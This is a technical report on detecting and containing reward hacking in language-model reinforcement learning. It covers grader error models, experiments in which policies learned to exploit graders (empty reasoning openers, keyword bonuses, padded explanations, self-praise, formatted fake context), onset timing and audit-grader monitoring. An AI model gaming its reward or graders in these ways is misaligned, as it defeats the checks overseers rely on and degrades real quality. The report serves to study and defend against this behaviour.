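# Detecting and Containing Grader Exploitation During Reinforcement Learning Runs

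## How a grader's errors enter a model during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in training a large language model. The model, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a rule that compares the final result with an answer key, a set of unit tests, a reward model trained on human preferences, or another language model instructed to judge the answers.

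A grader measures only roughly what its designers want. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective" that training can over-optimize. Grader exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, occurs when the score rises because the policy has learned to trigger the grader's repeated mistakes, not because its answers are better. A team wants to catch these mistakes before the policy learns to exploit them, and how much time it has depends on how the mistakes change the model's weights.

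### One pass through the loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into four steps: sampling, scoring, normalization and update. It describes the loop for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 and most of the experiments below use.

The policy receives a prompt and samples a group of answers to it, say eight. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The grader then gives each answer a reward, often just 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages by comparing each answer with its own group:

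$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $m$ is the group's mean reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The update then changes the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

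If the grader accepts two of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.62 and each rejected one about −0.54. If it accepts only one, that answer gets +2.47 and the other seven get −0.35. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. So a grader that inflates every answer's score by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the group mean removes the inflation. But the update has no information about why an answer scored well, so it reinforces whatever the accepted answers have in common and the rejected ones lack, whether that is sound reasoning or a turn of phrase that the grader rewards.

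### Scoring with a rubric

Many tasks have no answer key. For a medical question or an essay, developers often write a rubric, a list of requirements for that one prompt, and have a language model judge each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

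where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns those points by not having the fault. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a question about a feverish child has three criteria: name the temperature that calls for a doctor (weight 5), explain how to check for dehydration (weight 3), and recommend aspirin (a fault, so weight −2). An answer that names the temperature, doesn't explain how to check for dehydration, and avoids aspirin should score (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the grader wrongly accepts "keep an eye on fluids" as the dehydration explanation, the same answer scores 1.0. The advantage is calculated from the reward, so this 0.3 error carries into the update.

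Cheap graders often credit answers for criteria they don't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several language models' judgments with the majority vote of three frontier models on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of all its judgments and wrongly refused one in 6.8%. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its judgments and almost never wrongly refused it.

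### Quality, bias and noise

What these percentages leave open is whether the errors follow a pattern. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as a sum of three terms:

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The first term is the answer's true quality. $B$ is the bias, the part of the score that depends on features the grader rewards even though they don't make the answer better, such as length, flattery or self-praise. The last term is noise. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises over training while the average true quality stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe the terms separately in ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues built a grader whose bias they could measure. It adds a fixed bonus for one known feature to an otherwise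 clean score. The policy learned to collect the bonus in six of their eight combinations of feature and dataset.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) draws the corresponding distinction for graders that only accept or reject. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or answer, such as a keyword or layout. The policy can learn to produce a keyword that the grader wrongly rewards, but it can't make random errors fall in its favor.

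### Why random errors mostly cost time

Two error rates describe a grader with purely random errors: the false-positive rate FP, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate FN, the share of right answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, give the expected reward as

$$E[\text{reward}] = \text{FP} + (1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}) \times r_{\text{true}}$$

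with $r_{\text{true}}$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 10% errors each way, a right answer earns 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The constant 0.1 drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. What remains is the true ordering with its spread shrunk to 0.8, so over many groups right answers still come out ahead.

Rad and colleagues calculated how a grader's false positive rate (FP) and false negative rate (FN) affect GRPO. On average, the advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by (1 − FP − FN) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a prompt that the policy solves 17% of the time, this gap is about 2.7 with a perfect grader and about 1.9 with 10% errors each way. The direction of learning depends only on the sign of 1 − FP − FN. If it is positive, the share of wrong answers still shrinks toward zero, but more slowly.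 At zero the policy drifts, and below zero training makes it worse. In their runs with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, the direction changed where the theory predicts. However, the theory assumes unlimited training and treats both kinds of error alike. In the finite runs, false positives did somewhat more damage than false negatives for the same FP + FN.

The formula is linear, so a developer who knows both rates can also invert it to recover an unbiased reward. Gupta and Joshi found gains from corrections of this kind, but they found no test of one against a false positive that the policy could learn to trigger.

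### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report the most direct measurements in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, deliberately corrupted the test results during training, and evaluated the policy on 90 other problems with uncorrupted test results. In the main experiment, they flipped every result for the whole group of answers to a prompt with probability p, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. They made a new random draw each time a prompt appeared.

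Clean training reached a mean score of 0.890 over two late evaluations. Noisy runs with p up to 20% scored within one percentage point of that. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%, and performance fell substantially from 40% on. The intervals are wide relative to the small differences. At 20% noise, the data are compatible with a range from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

These figures somewhat understate the harm from noise, because flipping the whole group's results is an unusually mild kind. It exactly reverses every advantage in the group, so at noise rate p the average update is the clean one times (1 − 2p), which is 60% of full strength at 20% noise. Flipping each answer's results independently scrambles the ranking within the group. At 10% noise, whole-group flips left the final score at 0.883, against 0.884 for clean training, while flipping each answer independently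 gave 0.863 and flipping each single test gave 0.852, from two runs each. The grader also kept an uncorrupted penalty for answers without a code block, so the policy had a reliable signal to learn from at any noise level.

Other groups' results vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model still reached 72% on a standard mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, against about 76% without noise, whereas Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a separate set of experiments, with a fixed training budget and a penalty on distance from the starting model, models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The theory suggests that random errors only slow training down, but in practice they can do more damage.

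Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass, and the results changed. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy peaked at 0.871, not far below the clean peak of 0.900. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652 while the grader's own scores kept rising. These are single runs, and the two graders differ in more than one respect, but grader scores that rise while quality falls are the pattern expected from exploitation.

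### Why a systematic error can pay better than honest work

One of the graders that Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* was a small model fine-tuned to check mathematics answers against a reference. It was right 97.9% of the time on an ordinary test set, but it accepted an answer consisting only of the words "Thought process:" on 61% of problems.

Suppose this grader scores a policy on hard problems, which the untrained policy in the study solved about 17% of the time, and makes no other mistakes. A real attempt then earns about 0.17 on average, while the empty opener earns 0.61. Adding the 10% random errors from the earlier example raises the average for a real attempt only to about 0.23. A correct solution would earn 1, but the policy can't yet produce one reliably, whereas it can produce the opener every time because it is only two words and a colon.

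If one answer in a group of eight is the opener and the other seven are failed attempts, an accepted opener gets an advantage of +2.47, the same as the group's only correct solution would have received. Lyu and colleagues show that a pattern gains on average only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the group as a whole. Early in their runs, the vulnerable graders accepted around 20% of answers on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The opener, accepted 61% of the time, therefore gains a great deal on hard prompts and nothing on easy ones. Once openers fill most of a group, the group's mean acceptance rate approaches 61% and the average real attempt falls below it, so the update begins to suppress real attempts.

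Exploitation can start only if the policy sometimes writes the opener, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant such patterns in its earlier training to make that happen. A pattern's exposure is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. Exposure affects the onset of exploitation, which is the step at which exploitation first becomes measurable.

Averages taken before training miss the problem because the false-positive rate changes during training. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on decimal sums, using an exact checker to which they had deliberately added errors. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate climbed to almost 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every answer received the same reward, the advantages vanished, and accuracy stalled. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy kept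 most of its arithmetic ability, but its accuracy stalled below that of the clean run. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the policy began writing imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in the clean run, according to figures Gupta and Joshi report. Systematic false negatives did much less harm. A checker that rejected correct answers in one common format only delayed learning, because the policy stopped using that format.

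Real rubric graders also err in patterns. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly given credits from their training runs and found three types of error in roughly equal shares: crediting a requirement with several parts when only some were present, treating something the answer only implied as stated, and matching the topic instead of the specific claim. The proportions were nearly the same for a weak and a strong grader. A policy can learn to write answers that trigger each type of error.

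### Where the safeguards sit in the loop

Several safeguards monitor training without changing the model's updates, so they protect the model only if someone acts on the results. An audit grader scores the same answers as the training grader but never supplies reward, as with the three-model panel in the work of Mahmoud and colleagues. Human spot checks do the same for a small sample. Both happen just after the training grader scores the answers. Warning signs such as a sudden change in answer length come from data the run already produces.

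KL anchoring and early stopping restrain the policy. KL anchoring acts within each update. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a form in which training maximizes the reward minus a multiple of the policy's distance from a reference model. KL anchoring is optional, and Lyu and colleagues trained without it. Early stopping acts between updates, by ending the run or going back to a saved checkpoint. Neither method corrects the grader's error, so the grader still gives the opener 0.61.

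Refreshing a grader with new labels, new criteria, a new prompt or a new model changes the reward and every advantage computed from it afterwards. However, the new grader has errors of its own, and the old grader's scores have already shaped the policy.

Despite the number of proposals, the evidence for all of these defenses is limited. Of the studies Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only seven had tested a defense against exploitable false positives during a reinforcement learning run, each on a single task or a few models.

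## When exploitation begins and how fast it spreads

A safeguard has to find an exploit after the policy first produces it and before most answers contain it. The clearest measurements of this window come from runs where researchers planted the flaws and could count exploits at every step.

### Planted biases in the grader

Wang and colleagues' biased grader is part of a test environment called CHERRL. It uses Qwen3.5-27B to grade each answer twice. The first pass scores the answer against the rubric to give a clean score. The second checks for a single chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present. The feature is one of four: certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed three-part layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions (the HealthBench dataset) and instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct), rewarding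 one feature per run.

Wang and colleagues' rule for onset requires two signals at the same step. The first is the score gap, which here is the average reward minus the average clean score. Each answer gets a bonus of either 0.5 or nothing, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers earn the bonus. The second is the share of answers with a reward of at least 0.99 that contain the feature. They averaged both signals over five steps and tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. The onset is the step that the 12 pairs identified most often. By then, the policy has been producing the feature for some time.

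| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

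All runs used the same model, training method and bonus size, yet the latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest. Exploitation never began in the remaining two runs, which rewarded warm closings on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy hardly ever produced these features on those tasks and would have needed a much longer run to find them.

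They explain the differences in timing by the odds ratio in the last column, which compares how often the feature occurred in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was rarer in good answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. Training reinforces a feature that accompanies good answers even before the bonus has much effect, but when a feature occurs mostly in bad answers, the bonus first has to offset their low scores.

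This explanation fits each dataset separately, but it is based on only six runs, and the run with the highest ratio, 1.09, was the third to reach onset. Larger bonuses also led to earlier onset for the rewarded words on HealthBench, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Once exploitation began, it spread quickly. In every exploited run except the layout run, the feature's prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. For the rewarded words on HealthBench, prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, between steps 93 and 111. With the smaller bonus, the same rise took 29 steps. The layout run took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. The layout may have spread more slowly because it was hard for Qwen3-4B to write. When explicitly prompted, the model produced the layout in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95%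 for the other features.

Exploitation can leave a model worse than it was before training. The model that learned self-praise on HealthBench fell from a benchmark score of 42.8 before training to 36.1 afterward. Clean training raised the score to 47.4.

### Counting rewarded exploits

CHERRL plants a flaw in the grader. Lyu and colleagues instead taught the policy to occasionally trigger flaws that seven graders already had. Before reinforcement learning, they mixed 14 kinds of worthless answer into the policy's fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. These included stray symbols, gibberish, opening phrases with no reasoning after them, bare claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages.

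Lyu and colleagues state a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

$$x = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, 256 in these runs, $p$ is the pattern's share of the policy's answers, and FPR is the rate at which the grader accepts it. They predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

Each of the 36 main runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 300 steps. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. Exploitation was counted as starting when the share of wrong, accepted answers showing one pattern had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row, which happened in 12 runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. In five of the 12, it ranked highest on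 neither of the factors that make up exposure.

The false-positive rate is informative on its own. In the 24 runs that Lyu and colleagues did with their four main graders, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure therefore adds most when a team wants to know which of several accepted patterns will be exploited first.

The 12 winning patterns had each earned between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. These counts allow a rough estimate of timing. Suppose the policy produces a pattern in 2% of its answers and the grader accepts it 61% of the time:

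$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1 \text{ rewarded exploits per step}$$

The rate of exploitation grows during training, because every rewarded exploit makes the pattern more likely and the next step contains more of them. At a constant rate, the policy would collect 234 rewards in about 75 steps, 400 in about 128, and 804 in about 260. If the rate grew by 3% a step, the total would pass 400 after about 53 steps.

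Lyu and colleagues ran nearly this case twice, with only two patterns planted. The leading pattern made up a little over 2% of the policy's answers, and the grader accepted it 61% of the time. A formula fitted to the main runs (onset step ≈ 280 / exposure) predicted onset at about step 80, but it came at steps 60 and 50. Across all six runs of this kind, the winning pattern collected rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times its starting rate. Onset came earlier than predicted every time, though always within the predicted range, which is wide (44 to 153 for a predicted step of 82).

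Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs, a second pattern reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The grader accepted the second pattern more often, and this difference began to affect training once most answers in a group contained the first. Blocking a pattern with a rule can also shift exploitation to another pattern.

### Hard prompts make each exploit count for more

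The count of rewarded exploits treats all rewards as equal, but GRPO doesn't. If a share $q$ of a group of eight answers is accepted, each accepted answer gets the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On a hard prompt, an exploit may be the only accepted answer and get an advantage of about 2.5, as in the earlier example. On an easy prompt where five honest answers also succeed, $q$ is 6/8 and the exploit's advantage is only 0.54. Lyu and colleagues report an average advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones over the first 10 steps of the runs with vulnerable graders.

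In these experiments, exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. It appeared in 12 of 21 hard-prompt runs with planted patterns and in none of the 12 easy-prompt runs, where even patterns with an exposure of 9.4, three times that of the worked example, stayed flat. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. The formula still gives a team a reason to look first at the prompts that its policy usually fails.

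### Flaws that nobody planted

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, planted neither a bias nor a pattern. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The graders saw the problem and the proposed solution without a reference answer, and at the start they already accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers. His onset rule measures how far the false-positive rate has moved from its starting value toward 100%:

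$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

A grader that starts by accepting 45% of wrong answers reaches $h = 0.3$ when it accepts about 62% of them. Across 12 pairings of policy and grader, reaching that level took 13 to 49 steps on average, or roughly 800 to 3,200 answers at 64 per step. In the two-pattern runs of Lyu and colleagues, onset took 10,000 to 15,000 answers.

Much of the difference probably comes from how common the exploits were. The smaller policy solved about 22% of its training problems at first, and its weakest Qwen grader accepted 45% of wrong answers, so around 22 of every 64 answers were wrong and accepted from the first step. These were fluent solutions with a mistake in them, such as one that correctly reached 5 + 8 + 28 and then gave the sum as 31, so the policy didn't need to discover a strange string. The learning rate was also three times as high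 as in the other study.

By step 150 of these runs, the smaller policy's accuracy on held-out problems had fallen from 33% to 9%, while the grader's acceptance of the same answers had risen from 68% to 100%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader, exploitation began later, at 45 to 49 steps, and accuracy stayed flat. Grader size alone doesn't explain the delay, since exploitation began at 17 and 23 steps with graders of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two other families. Haosen Wang also tested whether the pace depends on how much stronger the grader is than the policy. Two planned comparisons gave evidence against this, but 12 pairings were too few to settle the question.

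Flaws that no one planted can also go unexploited at first. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a case that arose by accident in a set of 16 runs, which combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on question answering, with GPT-4o as the grader. Its score on a separate set of factual questions stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within the next few hundred.

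The policy had learned a layout with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. In an evaluation at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, and about 85% of the accepted answers were wrong. Su doesn't fully explain why 31.3% is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve, though both are far above the starting score.

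GPT-4o's mistakes were systematic. When Su had it grade the same answers to the factual questions five more times, it accepted 32% to 34% of them each time. Reformatting the untrained model's answers without changing their content raised its score from 5.3% to 17.3%, so the grader favored the layout even before training exploited it. The separate questions didn't protect against this because the same grader scored them. Su later switched to a shorter grading prompt and has not seen the problem since, but it had appeared in only one of the original 16 runs.

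Chance and training settings affect timing too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs on coding problems with built-in loopholes, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited a loophole. A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset came earlier when runs used more answers per prompt or presented easy problems before hard ones.

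This qualifies the result on exposure. Lyu and colleagues mostly compared patterns within a run, where the model, prompts and settings are the same for every pattern, whereas Deng and colleagues compared runs in which these differed. Deng and colleagues also found that exploitation begins at different steps even in runs with identical settings. When they used the median onset step of five real runs to predict the median of five others with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. A simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model had an error of 11.3% on new settings for the larger one. A run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the next run will also be free of it.

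### Auditing a grader before training

Teams can measure some of this risk before the first update. Lyu and colleagues first submit each suspicious string as the answer to 471 problems and record how often the grader accepts it. They then sample the starting policy 16 times on each of 250 problems, count how often each pattern occurs, and rank the patterns by the product of the two rates. The 4,000 samples are about 5% of the answers in one training run. Among the 21 runs on hard prompts with planted patterns, exploitation developed in 12 of the 13 where the top-ranked pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92 rewarded exploits per step, and in none of the eight below that level.

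A similar check works for unit tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from untrained models to find which coding problems had tests that accepted wrong programs. The resulting ranking of problems correlated with where rewarded false positives later appeared during training, at 0.70 to 0.81 in three model families.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, audited graders without sampling from a policy. The graders scored explanations of why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked an action, and a program could compute exactly which facts had decided the outcome. The researchers wrote test explanations of known quality, then measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

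One grader rewarded an explanation if the facts it cited were enough to determine the decision, so citing every fact always met the requirement. This grader scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time and tended to score too high. During training, the policy learned to pad its explanations, citing eight facts in one case where three mattered. Its score under this grader reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A grader with 30% random errors favored the worse explanation more often (31% of the time), but it weakened learning without causing padding. The direction of a grader's errors therefore matters as well as their number.

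Another grader checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. It accepted almost everything, so 137 of 150 steps had no effect on the model. Arunkumar and colleagues needed a short trial run in addition to the audit to predict this kind of stall. The audit also didn't predict the size of the damage, which varied between replications even though its direction stayed the same.

All these audits examine outputs that exist before training. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. An audit's results may therefore no longer hold as the policy improves during training, although they found no study that measured this directly. A team can use an audit to decide which known patterns to watch, but it still needs checks during the run.

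### How often to check

Suppose a team checks for exploitation every $k$ steps and needs $d$ more steps to get the result and stop the run. In the worst case, exploitation becomes detectable just after a check, and the team stops the run $k + d$ steps later. If the team waits for a second positive check to rule out a chance result, the worst-case delay is $2k + d$ steps.

The prevalence of the rewarded words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A team that can detect 20% prevalence and needs three steps to react has 15 steps to catch the rise if it wants to act before 60%. It can check every 15 steps if one positive result is enough, or about every seven if it requires two. Checks 100 steps apart could miss the entire rise. There is even less time with the weakest graders in Haosen Wang's study, where $h$ went from 0.3 to 0.5 in about four to six steps.

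These figures suggest checking about every 10 steps, or every five if the grader is weak. Such checks can add little computation. Lyu and colleagues evaluated 200 answers every 10 steps, and the policy generated 2,560 training answers over the same interval, so evaluation added about 8% to the number of answers.

Checks should start almost immediately. In the worked example, onset would be at about step 22 with the smallest observed count (234 rewards) and the fastest observed growth (3.4 times the starting rate). Haosen Wang's earliest average onset was step 13. A check at step 0 also gives a baseline for distinguishing learned exploitation from the grader's initial mistakes, which are easy to confuse with it. Checks have to continue to the end of the run, since self-praise in CHERRL and the layout in Su's run appeared only after 400 steps or more.

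The intervals are starting points, because step counts don't transfer directly between runs with different learning rates and numbers of answers per step. All the policies that exploited their graders in these studies had about 4 billion parameters or fewer. A larger policy might find exploits sooner, or find ones that no detector covers. CHERRL's bonus rewards one well-defined feature at a time, whereas a real grader has many overlapping biases. If a policy gradually came to exploit several of them, it would be harder to tell when the exploitation began.

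The planted patterns probably make some exploits look easier to find than they are. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers from Lyu and colleagues' policy matched any of the 14 patterns, and their three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. However, fluent wrong answers don't need to be planted, and under Haosen Wang's graders they produced the earliest onsets of all.

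## Scoring the same outputs with a second, held-out grader

Frequent checks help only if they measure something the training grader's scores don't show. The most direct method is to have an audit grader score the policy's answers as well. If the training grader's scores rise and the audit grader's scores don't, the policy has probably learned something that only the training grader rewards.

### The procedure

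Before training, the team sets aside a few hundred prompts. At each checkpoint the policy answers all of them, and both graders score the same answers with the same rubric, the same grading instructions and the same formula for combining judgments into a score. For $n$ answers at step $t$, the score gap is

$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s^{\text{train}}_{i,t} - s^{\text{audit}}_{i,t}\right)$$

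The team records $G_0$ for the starting policy and then follows the change, $G_t - G_0$.

The decomposition by Wang and colleagues into quality, bias and noise explains what the gap measures. Both graders score the same answer, so its true quality cancels:

$$G_t = \left(\bar{B}_{\text{train}} - \bar{B}_{\text{audit}}\right) + \text{noise}$$

Averaging over many answers shrinks the noise, leaving the training grader's average bias relative to the audit grader's. Any bias the two graders share cancels out, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues built their panel from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different model families. All three received the same grading instructions as the training grader.

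The sampling settings also have to stay fixed. In one of Haosen Wang's pairings, the policy's accuracy rose 23 points by step 50 when it picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities, but only 3.5 points, which is within measurement error, when it always picked the most probable word. Training had mostly made the random samples more like the answer the policy already preferred. A team that changed the sampling method between checkpoints could mistake such an effect for learning.

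The choice of grader can matter as much as the training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares five graders that used the same rubric to train the same 4-billion-parameter model. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, against 0.257 for the untrained model, and no grader was best on every medical theme. A team should therefore first compare a candidate audit grader with human labels, using examples that were not used to write its prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a grading prompt tuned on 15 code directories matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

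### New prompts with the same grader

Developers routinely test models on prompts held out from training. This shows whether a model has merely memorized its training problems, but it doesn't reveal a grader's bias, because a policy that has learned to write in a way the grader favors will do so on new prompts too.

Haosen Wang's runs show how misleading the result can be. He tested the smaller policy on 200 held-out problems while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen grader supplied the reward. Over 150 steps, the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 33% to 25%. Su's accidental case had the same cause.

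Re-scoring the same outputs with a different grader can reverse the first grader's result. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a rubric grader scored seven language models higher, by up to 8.4%, when they ran continuously. A grader from another model family then re-scored every transcript and gave the continuous mode lower scores for all seven. The two graders' rankings of the models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

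The second grader sometimes confirms the gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose developers optimized its prompt without changing its weights. On 12 held-out tasks, the original graders measured an improvement of 0.069 and a grader from another family measured 0.129.

### The exploitation rate

The score gap says how far the two graders disagree, but not how much of the policy's latest progress is false. Mahmoud and colleagues measure this with the exploitation rate. They take the criteria that the training grader credits at the current checkpoint but didn't credit at the previous one, and calculate what share of them the whole panel rejects:

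$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models judge it not met. The sums run over every criterion of every audit prompt.

Take a single question about a feverish child, with five criteria and audits at steps 100 and 125:

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, step 100 | Training grader, step 125 | Panel rejections, step 125 |
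|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the temperature that calls for a doctor | 5 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Explains how to check for dehydration | 3 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| States the interval between doses | 2 | not met | met | 2 of 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 4 | met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Says when to call an ambulance | 6 | not met | not met | 3 of 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the dehydration criterion, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. At step 125 the training grader's score is 14/20 = 0.70. A majority of the panel accepts only the first criterion, so the panel's score is 5/20 = 0.25 and the score gap is 0.45.

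The warning signs add to the score gap but not to the exploitation rate, because the training grader was already giving credit for them at step 100. The gap measures all the false credit in the current answers, while the exploitation rate covers only the policy's latest gains. The gap can therefore grow while the rate stays at 20%, since each checkpoint may add more false credit.

### A weak and a strong grader

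Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, on medical or science prompts and with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader. All other settings were the same. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 held-out prompts from its domain.

| Domain | Training grader | Agreement with panel | False credits, share of all judgments | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
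| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The agreement and false-credit figures come from the untrained model's answers. The false-credit figure is a share of all judgments, so it understates the false-positive rate. If 70% of the criteria are really unmet, false credits in 10.3% of all judgments mean the grader accepts about 15% of the unmet criteria.

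In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.36 at step 150, then stayed between 0.36 and 0.38 up to step 450. The training grader's score kept rising, but almost none of its later gains appeared in the panel's score. HealthBench, which used another grader, supports the panel's result. The untrained model scored 0.214 on it. By step 450, the policy trained with the weak grader had reached 0.277, and the one trained with the strong grader had reached 0.316.

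The result held for larger policies than those in the timing studies. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started at about 39% on the medical prompts and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher panel scores, but the false share of their new credits grew just as much. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one run per setting, so their error margins cover the choice of prompts but not variation between runs.

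### What the graders wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each false credit, together with the training grader's explanation and the panel's three explanations, and had it write one sentence on why the grader had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories.

The largest of the three categories, at 36.0%, was credit for partly met requirements. In nearly all of these cases, the criterion demanded two things and the answer contained one. In another 34.6%, the grader treated something unstated as stated, and in about half of those it overlooked a missing reason or qualification. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches.

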